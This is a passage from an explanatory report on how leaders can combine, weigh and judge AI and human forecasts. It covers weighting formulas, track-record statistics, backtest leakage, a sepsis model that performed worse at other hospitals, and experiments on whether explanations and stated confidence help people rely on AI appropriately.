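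| Director's weight | Combined error if the director's error is 15 | Combined error if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.23 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.37 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 10.2 | 8.1 |

A weight of 0.37, about halfway between the calculated weight and an equal one, is close to the best in both cases. Some statistical methods similarly move estimated weights towards equality, and it makes sense to move them further when the track record is short.

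Most research on the puzzle combines economic or statistical forecasts of broadly similar quality. The difference in quality may be much larger between an AI forecaster with a strong public record and a manager who has never tracked their own accuracy. Equal weights are a good starting point when nobody knows which forecaster is better, but a poor choice when there is good evidence.

### When to choose one forecast

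In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared averaging two people's estimates with choosing one of them. Averaging did better in most of the situations they analysed, except when one person was much more accurate and it was easy to tell which, especially if the two made similar mistakes.

The formula implies that, if errors are unrelated, a plain average beats the better forecaster until the worse one's typical error is roughly 1.73 times as large. The cutoff falls to 1.46 with a correlation of 0.3 and to 1.23 with a correlation of 0.6. The finance director's ratio of 1.5 is just above the 1.46 cutoff. These figures assume that the leader picks the right forecaster, and picking the wrong one would lead to larger errors.

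People tend to pick one estimate too often when they could average. In Soll and Larrick's experiments, participants kept their own estimate or adopted the other person's in nearly half of cases, and averaged in only about a fifth. One reason is that many people misunderstand averaging. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* reports that they often think the average of two estimates is no more accurate than the typical individual estimate. That is true only when both estimates are on the same side of the truth. If sales turn out to be 215, forecasts of 200 and 230 are each wrong by 15, but their average is exactly right.

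People also weigh estimates differently when one of them is their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* describes an experiment in which people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's, despite getting the same feedback about accuracy. A company could therefore have a colleague combine the director's forecast with the AI's.

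Yes-or-no predictions can't be averaged, so someone has to choose whenever the person and the AI disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when this produces synergy, meaning that the pair is right more often than either alone. Suppose the pair always accepts an answer on which both agree, and the AI is the more accurate of the two. The condition for synergy is then that more than half of the person's overrides are right, which is also the condition for improving on a statistical rule. If the person is more accurate, the AI must be right in more than half of the cases in which the person gives way to it.

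Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions on seven clinical datasets where doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The override column below covers cases where the doctor disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
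| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Doctors working with AI beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in the three studies where the doctors were initially more accurate, but in none of the four where the AI was. This matches the pattern in Vaccaro's meta-analyses. Campagner and colleagues call it a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much better AI can discourage people from correcting it. A simpler explanation is that, as with statistical rules, a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to find, so even an equally attentive doctor's overrides are more likely to be wrong. Seven studies, most of which used simulated AI advice, can't distinguish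 between these explanations.

To combine two forecasters well, a leader needs to know something about which cases each one gets wrong, as well as how accurate each is overall. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg that a rule based only on each side's overall accuracy can't generally guarantee synergy.

### Combining probabilities

The same weights can be used to average probabilities, but there is an alternative that treats confident forecasts differently. Log-odds pooling converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithm, averages the results and converts back:

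log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = d × the average of log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is each forecast and P is the pooled one. With d = 1 this is ordinary log-odds pooling, and a larger d pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. The last column of the table uses d = √3, about 1.73.

| Two forecasts | Plain average | Log-odds pooling | Log-odds pooling, pushed (d = 1.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 15% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 13.5% |
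| 40% and 2% | 21% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 92% |

The first two methods give nearly the same result when the forecasts are moderate. They differ more when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%, because log-odds pooling treats the step from 4% to 2% as about as large as the step from 50% to 33%. This is sensible if the forecaster who says 2% has good grounds for being so sure, but averaging is safer if that forecaster is overconfident. A single forecast of 0% also forces the log-odds pool to 0%, whatever the other forecasts are, so an organization that uses this method should limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

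Moving a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% than the average of the individual forecasts makes sense when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two analysts each find a different fact that alone raises the chance to 80%. Each fact multiplies the odds by four, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%. If both analysts found the same fact, the combined forecast should stay at 80%.

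The push should be away from the starting point, which may not be 50%. If the base rate is 10% and two analysts with separate evidence both say 20%, their combined evidence implies 36%. The standard formula pushes away from 50%, so it would lower their forecast to 8%.

The other reason to push a forecast away from 50% is that the forecaster habitually hedges. Alur and colleagues found that language models do this. On 498 ForecastBench questions, pushing their system's average forecast by a factor of 1.73 improved its Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Fitting the correction on a different set of questions gave 0.110. Pushing log-odds pools gave 0.109, so the push mattered more than the pooling method. Pushing also improved superforecasters' median forecasts, with a best factor of 1.72.

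A leader who buys forecasts should first ask whether the seller has already applied such a correction. Alur's system does so by default, and pushing its forecasts even further from 50% could make them overconfident. Pushing also makes a forecast less accurate whenever it is on the wrong side of 50%.

### When a weaker forecast improves a stronger one

In a November 2025 report, Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater tested combining forecasts, using 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that had closed in April and May 2025. They left out markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. They forecast each market as of five different dates, giving 1,610 questions.

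| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster (their system) | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Combination, one-third AI and two-thirds market | 0.106 |

The AI was less accurate than the market, but adding its forecasts improved the market's score by about 4%. Under the formula for the best weights, these figures imply that the AI's errors and the market's were highly correlated, at about 0.8. Because the two were nearly equal in accuracy, the AI's weight would fall to zero only if the correlation reached 0.94. By the same calculation, a plain average would have scored about 0.107, almost as good as the fitted weights.

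The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. The true uncertainty may be larger, because five questions about one market all have the same outcome. The forecasts were also retrospective, so the system's searches could have turned up news from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of search results, and found that it made almost no difference to their ForecastBench scores. But the gain is only 0.005, so even a few such results could account for some of it.

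Combining the AI's forecast with the market price did not help on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The AI alone scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the combination 0.079 (lower is better). The AI had apparently seen the market price already, since it scored 0.085 without it. Adding the price again would then give the price too much weight, although with only 76 questions, the difference between the AI and the combination could also be chance.

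### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose one supplier in five misses a deadline, and a credit downgrade makes the odds of a miss four times as high. A purchasing director reads a report of a supplier's downgrade and raises the estimated chance of a miss from 20% to 50%. An AI given the same report also forecasts 50%. If the director treats this as independent confirmation and multiplies the odds by four again, the estimate rises to 80%, even though there is no new evidence.

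Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, modelled a person who knows how accurate their own information and the AI's advice are, and whose only mistake is treating the two as independent. The advice always helps if the person already knows less than half of the AI's evidence. If they already know more than half, advice from a weak AI makes their forecasts worse.

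In one version of the model, the person already has two-thirds of the AI's evidence, and the person's own evidence is as informative as the starting estimate. The AI's advice makes the person's forecast worse when the AI has less than about two-thirds as much evidence as the person. When the AI has more than about 1.1 times as much, using its forecast unchanged is best. The person with advice beats both the AI alone and the person alone only in the narrow range between these points. Someone who properly accounted for the evidence they share with the AI would never do worse by seeing its advice.

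Double counting is harder to notice when the AI's forecast reaches a leader through other people. In the sales example, the AI forecasts 200 and the director privately thinks 230. After seeing the AI's forecast, the director moves 40% of the way towards it and tells the chief executive 218. The chief executive, who also has the AI's forecast, gives the director's number a weight of 0.23 and arrives at 204, instead of the 207 that the director's original 230 would have produced. The AI's forecast therefore gets 86% of the weight instead of 77%, and the chief executive loses some of what the director knew.

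If the chief executive knows how far the director moved toward the AI's forecast, they can work back to the director's original estimate of 230, but it is much easier to have the director write down an estimate before seeing the AI's. Alternatively, the director can combine the two estimates, and the chief executive can leave the result alone. A director who has already given the AI a weight of 0.77 will report 207, and mixing in the AI's 200 again can only move the forecast away from the best answer.

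The same problem grows with the number of advisers. If five managers have all read an AI forecast of 15% and each then estimates about 20%, their agreement may be mostly the AI's forecast counted five times.

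## What track record justifies deference on a new question?

A good track record justifies deference only if skill produced it and the same skill applies to the new question. Luck can put a mediocre forecaster at the top of a leaderboard, and a forecaster that is excellent on one kind of question can be poor on another.

### How many questions rule out luck?

Suppose two AI forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions, and a buyer wants to know which has the better Brier score. If they typically disagree by about 20 percentage points on questions that could go either way, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2 from question to question. The buyer then needs roughly this many questions:

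questions = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ true gap)²

That gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size, using a test that wrongly detects a gap 5% of the time when the two are equally good.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions, standard deviation 0.2 | Questions, standard deviation 0.065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 126 | 13 |
| 0.02 | 785 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 3,140 | 332 |

A difference of 0.01 is about a quarter of the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench. Few organizations could ask enough questions of their own to detect a difference that small.

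The last column shows a more favourable case. Dominus's confidence interval for superforecasters on 57 market questions implies that the difference between their scores and the market's had a standard deviation of about 0.065 across questions. This standard deviation is small because their forecasts stayed close to the market price. Even so, their true advantage over the market could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.035.

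All these figures assume that the questions are unrelated. If 3,100 questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the questions provide only as much evidence as about 1,100 unrelated ones.

### Rare events

Track records are least informative about rare events. Suppose a forecaster has given a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none has happened. If the true rate were 1%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events, so the record doesn't clearly rule out that rate. It also doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean the forecasts were a hundred times too high.

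Forecasts of 1% and 2% get nearly the same score. If 1% is right, their expected Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0100, and detecting the difference reliably takes about 3,100 questions. The gap in the log score looks larger, at 0.003, but both scores depend on the same handful of events. But for a company facing a possible $1 billion loss, the difference between 1% and 2% is $10 million in expected losses.

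A good average score can also hide a lack of skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score of about 0.1.

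Simulations can make up for the shortage of rare events, because researchers can replay the same situation many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran cities in an open-source version of SimCity 1,000 times from each starting point and counted how often disasters and other events happened. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the average forecasts of 24 language models ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models overestimating less. Some overestimation was unavoidable, because the researchers picked these questions by their true probability and the models saw only a partial report on each city.

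### Backtests that leak the answer

Live forecasts can take months or years to resolve, so developers often use backtests, in which they ask a system about past events while trying to hide the outcomes. This is hard because a question can reveal its own answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a system to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If the system knows the forecast is being scored in 2025, it can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one backtest and 10% in another gave away their answers in this way.

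Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page in such a list were correctly dated, the ranking would still contain clues to what happened later.

A little leakage can improve a score a lot. Suppose a forecast without leakage would have been 40% for an event that happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That is 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and show that a common check for leakage doesn't work.

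One check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. But scores can fall over time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after that cutoff, which the models could not have memorized, and four still scored significantly better on the earlier of these events. This is probably because training data is more informative about the period just after it ends than about later periods. Better tests look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier. Using such tests, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage around the cutoff in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, so a backtest can still be useful evidence.

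### Picking the winner

The winner of a forecasting contest with many entrants has probably been lucky as well as skilful. Suppose 100 equally good systems each answer 100 questions, and luck shifts a system's score on each question with a standard deviation of 0.2. If their luck is unrelated, the top scorer's average score will look about 0.05 better than it should, which is more than the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people. Real systems make similar mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

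Dominus counted 90 ForecastBench entries that might be exactly as accurate as the market price. If all of them were, about two would look significantly better than the market by chance, and two did. A buyer can guard against choosing a lucky entry by testing the winner on new questions, as Metaculus does when it picks its bot team on one set of questions and scores it on another.

Contests can also reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who, before the 2024 US presidential election, answers dozens of questions about 2025 as if one candidate were certain to win. This forecaster has a roughly equal chance of an excellent score or a terrible one. A careful forecaster who allows for both outcomes will almost never come first. Testing over several periods with different major events exposes this kind of gamble.

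### Easy questions and old models

A record full of easy questions is weak evidence of skill on hard ones. If 90% of a forecaster's questions are nearly settled, with a true probability of 2%, and the other 10% are coin tosses, someone with no skill on the coin tosses can still get an expected Brier score of 0.043 (lower is better). That looks far better than the superforecasters' 0.097 on ForecastBench.

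The questions can also cover a narrow range of subjects. In an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, about half came from a single database of armed conflicts. Good Judgment points out that the benchmark asks only yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's clients want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values.

Companies also replace models faster than long-range forecasts resolve, so a seller with a five-year record may have no system that is five years old. An old record can understate a new model's skill, since Metaculus's bot team went from well behind Metaculus's Pro forecasters to level with them in about a year. But a new model isn't always better at every task. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models 12 weeks of pre-vaccine measles counts from American states and asked for a range of likely future values. More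 capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

The stronger models projected the measles outbreaks' rapid growth further upward, so some of their high estimates were far too high once cases peaked and fell. Yes-or-no questions about the same outbreaks did not reveal this problem. In a similar test on Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

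This pattern may not hold elsewhere. When the same research group later tested range forecasts in a strategy game, with many more replays, the more capable models tended to do better at every horizon. A buyer who needs range forecasts of something that grows quickly should therefore test the new model on that task rather than assume it is better or worse than the old one.

### Conditional and causal questions

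Leaders often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, and a causal forecast estimates what difference an action would make. The two can point in opposite directions. If shops usually cut prices when demand is weak, sales may be low after a price cut even though they are higher than they would have been without it.

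According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found that the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions. Causal forecasts are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

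The institute planned to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times. Lee and colleagues have now published results for conditional questions. Each of 24 models read a report on a game at turn 60, made a forecast, learned one true fact about later turns and revised the forecast. When the fact mattered, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they so often revised too much or too little that, on average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the originals.

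Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasting with a simulated epidemic. They asked models how many people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population got a vaccine. All 23 models that gave complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report as the models.

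*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether models could predict the effects of changes to saved Freeciv games, such as adding money to a civilization's treasury. The models shifted their forecasts as much for "placebo" changes, which should have had little or no effect, as for the real ones. In the main test, nine of the eleven models predicted the size of the effects much less accurately than if they had always predicted no change. Most could still predict the direction better than chance, but models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not consistently good at predicting the effects of changes.

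Both groups tested general language models, and Lee and colleagues mostly used low reasoning settings, so specialized forecasters may do better. Until someone shows that they do, the direction of a causal forecast deserves more weight than its size. A leader can also run a placebo test by asking the system to forecast the effect of a change that shouldn't matter. If its sales forecast moves by three points when the company changes the carpet in its head office, a three-point difference between two real plans is little reason to prefer one of them.

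### Forecasts of AI progress

Some subjects are hard for nearly all forecasters. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Alexander doesn't say who made the forecast or how they worded the question, and there seems to be no other published account.

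The outcome is much better documented. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* reports that OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, on September 8, and checked it with the proof language Lean. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together, so the exact wording of the forecasting question could matter. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about ten months before the solution, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

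One miss proves little, but there were earlier ones. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and related trends. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to four AI results that later happened. The 2.3% was for a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

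These four results were clearly related, since faster progress in general would make each more likely. The record is therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 only if they were unrelated.

People who follow AI closely have a more mixed record. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, made forecasts for the end of 2025.

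| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress, but predicting faster progress in every case would have made two of these five forecasts less accurate. Leaders who plan around AI should look at a forecaster's record on the measure their plans depend on, such as revenue or test scores.

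### Forecasts decades ahead

The 2022 tournament also tested whether short-term accuracy can settle disagreements about long-term risk. If the people most worried about human extinction had also been the most accurate on near-term questions, that would have been a reason to trust their worries. After 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on various risks by 2100.

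Short-term skill may still help with long-term forecasts despite this result. The participants were about equally accurate, and the averages of the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. With so little difference in skill, and only 38 questions to measure it, the tournament was unlikely to show who was right about 2100. The result does mean that both sides of the argument include good short-term forecasters.

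Accuracy also varied by subject. Experts were less surprised than superforecasters by progress in AI, but their forecasts on climate technology were less accurate. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who chose between the two groups based on their answers to AI questions would have chosen the less accurate group for carbon capture.

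Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for most of a century, so deference to them has to rest mainly on the quality of the arguments behind them.

### A sepsis model that did not travel

Hospitals have learned that a model with a large track record can fail in a new place. Epic, a medical records software company, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

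*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In random pairs of one stay with sepsis and one without, the model gave the sepsis stay the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

Much of the problem was probably that Epic and the hospital were predicting different things. Epic had defined sepsis by hospital billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a clue, but doctors often already suspect an infection when they order antibiotics. More data of the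 same kind would not have fixed either problem.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests at other hospitals in which the equivalent figure ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

Epic later released a second version and adjusted it to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, where the figure ranged from 82% to 92%. Epic's own tests had found 83% to 86%, so they were a much better guide to performance elsewhere than they had been for the first version. But the same score still meant different things at different health systems. To catch 60% of cases, one had to sound the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and another at 37. More than 100 organizations still used the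 first version in August 2025, and the second version's record can't be used to judge it.

### What a useful record contains

Lange's rule that a question should fall within a system's validated domain needs a practical test. Suppose a purchasing director wants forecasts of late deliveries, and about one delivery in five is late. This invented record would be a good reason to defer:

| What the record needs | Example |
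|---|---|
| Live forecasts | 400 forecasts with dates that prove the seller made them before the outcomes, and none left out |
| The same question type and horizon | Every question asks whether a supplier will miss a deadline 60 to 120 days away |
| A base-rate comparison | A Brier score of 0.12, against 0.16 for saying 20% every time |
| A named version | The same model, instructions and search tools throughout |

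If the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the deliveries are unrelated, the system's true advantage over the base rate is probably between 0.02 and 0.06. A simple baseline like the base rate can be hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

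The record still doesn't show whether the system forecasts better than the director. To find out, the company would need the director to forecast the same deliveries. When the seller releases a new version, the company can run both versions on the next few hundred deliveries before it switches.

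## Do explanations and stated confidence help people decide when to rely on AI?

A track record shows how accurate a forecaster usually is, but not whether a particular forecast is better than usual. To judge that, people mostly rely on the AI's explanation and how confident it seems. In most experiments, explanations have made people follow AI more often without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

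### Two effects of an explanation

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An explanation that only makes an AI more persuasive doesn't help people do either. Suppose a manager answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help.

| Effect of the explanation | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Manager's right answers if the AI gets 70 right | If the AI gets 40 right |
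|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 64 | 58 |
| Makes the AI more persuasive | 90% | 70% | 72 | 54 |
| Helps tell good advice from bad | 80% | 40% | 74 | 68 |

Both kinds of explanation help when the AI is good, so the manager may not be able to tell from their results which kind they are getting. The persuasive explanation does harm when the AI is poor.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested AI explanations on three tasks, with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words behind the answer left their accuracy almost unchanged,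 at 88%.

The explanations made people more accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the best evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

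Explanations can fail even when they plainly show that something is wrong. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who also saw which parts of the X-ray the AI had used, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

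Explanations written by language models have had similar effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and made no detectable difference to their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder for people to tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

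This pattern would also explain a result in Vaccaro's 2026 meta-analysis. People gained more from AI that came with explanations, but the explanations had no reported effect on synergy, which requires people to catch some of the AI's mistakes.

One recent experiment did find both benefits. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used LSAT questions and compared four kinds of help.

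| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Got the answer right when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, but they still missed more than half of its mistakes. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, which may have let people check the explanation against the text. But that can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no gain from short explanations written by an expert.

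### When checking is easy

The results may be mixed because many explanations take as much effort to check as doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its suggested path went through a wall.

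Some participants saw the path drawn on the maze. They accepted fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard work, but the drawing made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Other participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation.

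Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the mistakes obvious by turning the path blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people readily reject advice they can see is bad. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, presumably because it made checking more worthwhile.

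### What can a reader check in a forecast?

Suppose an AI gives a 20% chance that a regulator will block a merger. It says that the regulator blocked 12 of 60 comparable mergers, cites a news report that officials have asked for more documents, and assumes a decision by June. A reader can check each of these:

- **The source.** The reader can open the news report and see whether it is recent and says what the AI claims.
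- **The base rate.** The reader can ask for the list of 60 mergers. If 20 were in an industry where the regulator never intervenes, the rate among the rest is 12 in 40, or 30%.
- **The assumption.** The company's lawyers may know whether a decision by June is realistic.

It is much harder to check how the AI weighed these facts. If a forecast starts from a base rate and multiplies the odds for each new factor, a reader can easily follow the arithmetic but may still have no way to tell whether a request for documents should double the odds or leave them unchanged.

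Checking a forecast also proves less than checking a solution to a maze. A path that goes through a wall is wrong, but a forecast based on an outdated article may still be about right. A reader who finds a bad source has a good reason to ask the AI for a new forecast without it, but doesn't know whether the first one was too high or too low.

Evidence also helps only if people look at it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on eight factual claims or do more research. Two pieces of evidence for each claim were one click away on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that provided links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them.

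Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Written explanations made no significant difference to this, but they reduced checking. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. The reduced checking did no detectable harm in this study, where the evidence was short and fairly reliable. That may not hold for a forecast with 212 sources, because nobody will open them all. Showing the few most important passages next to the forecast would help.

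Checking can also be superficial. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources. Some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy, and AI forecasts are usually full of statistics.

### Committing to an answer first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Of three other groups, one had to answer first, one had to wait 30 seconds, and one had to click a button to see the suggestion. The main analysis pooled these three groups.

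| Share who found the right ingredient | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

The delays helped people resist wrong suggestions, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy on meals the AI got right was about 72% with an immediate suggestion and 67% with a delay, so people also missed some good advice when the suggestion was delayed.

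Results did not differ significantly among the three delays, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than simply waiting. People also found the delayed versions more complex. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking, though they liked these versions less.

When people write down their own forecast before seeing the AI's, the main risk is that they will rely on the AI too little, because people tend to discount advice once they have an estimate of their own. An executive who discounts an excellent AI's forecast may end up with a worse one than an executive who had formed no estimate, unless someone else combines the executive's forecast with the AI's. Writing down a number takes a minute, which is little time for an important decision but adds up over hundreds of routine forecasts.

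### Do people read confidence correctly?

People respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose their eight claims so that the AI was right equally often whether its stated certainty was high or low. Participants, who had no way of knowing this, used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

When an AI doesn't state its confidence as a number, people infer it from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They also measured the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, but did not show this number to participants.

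People overestimated the models' accuracy. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Many of the questions were too hard for the participants to answer themselves, so they had little besides the text to judge by.

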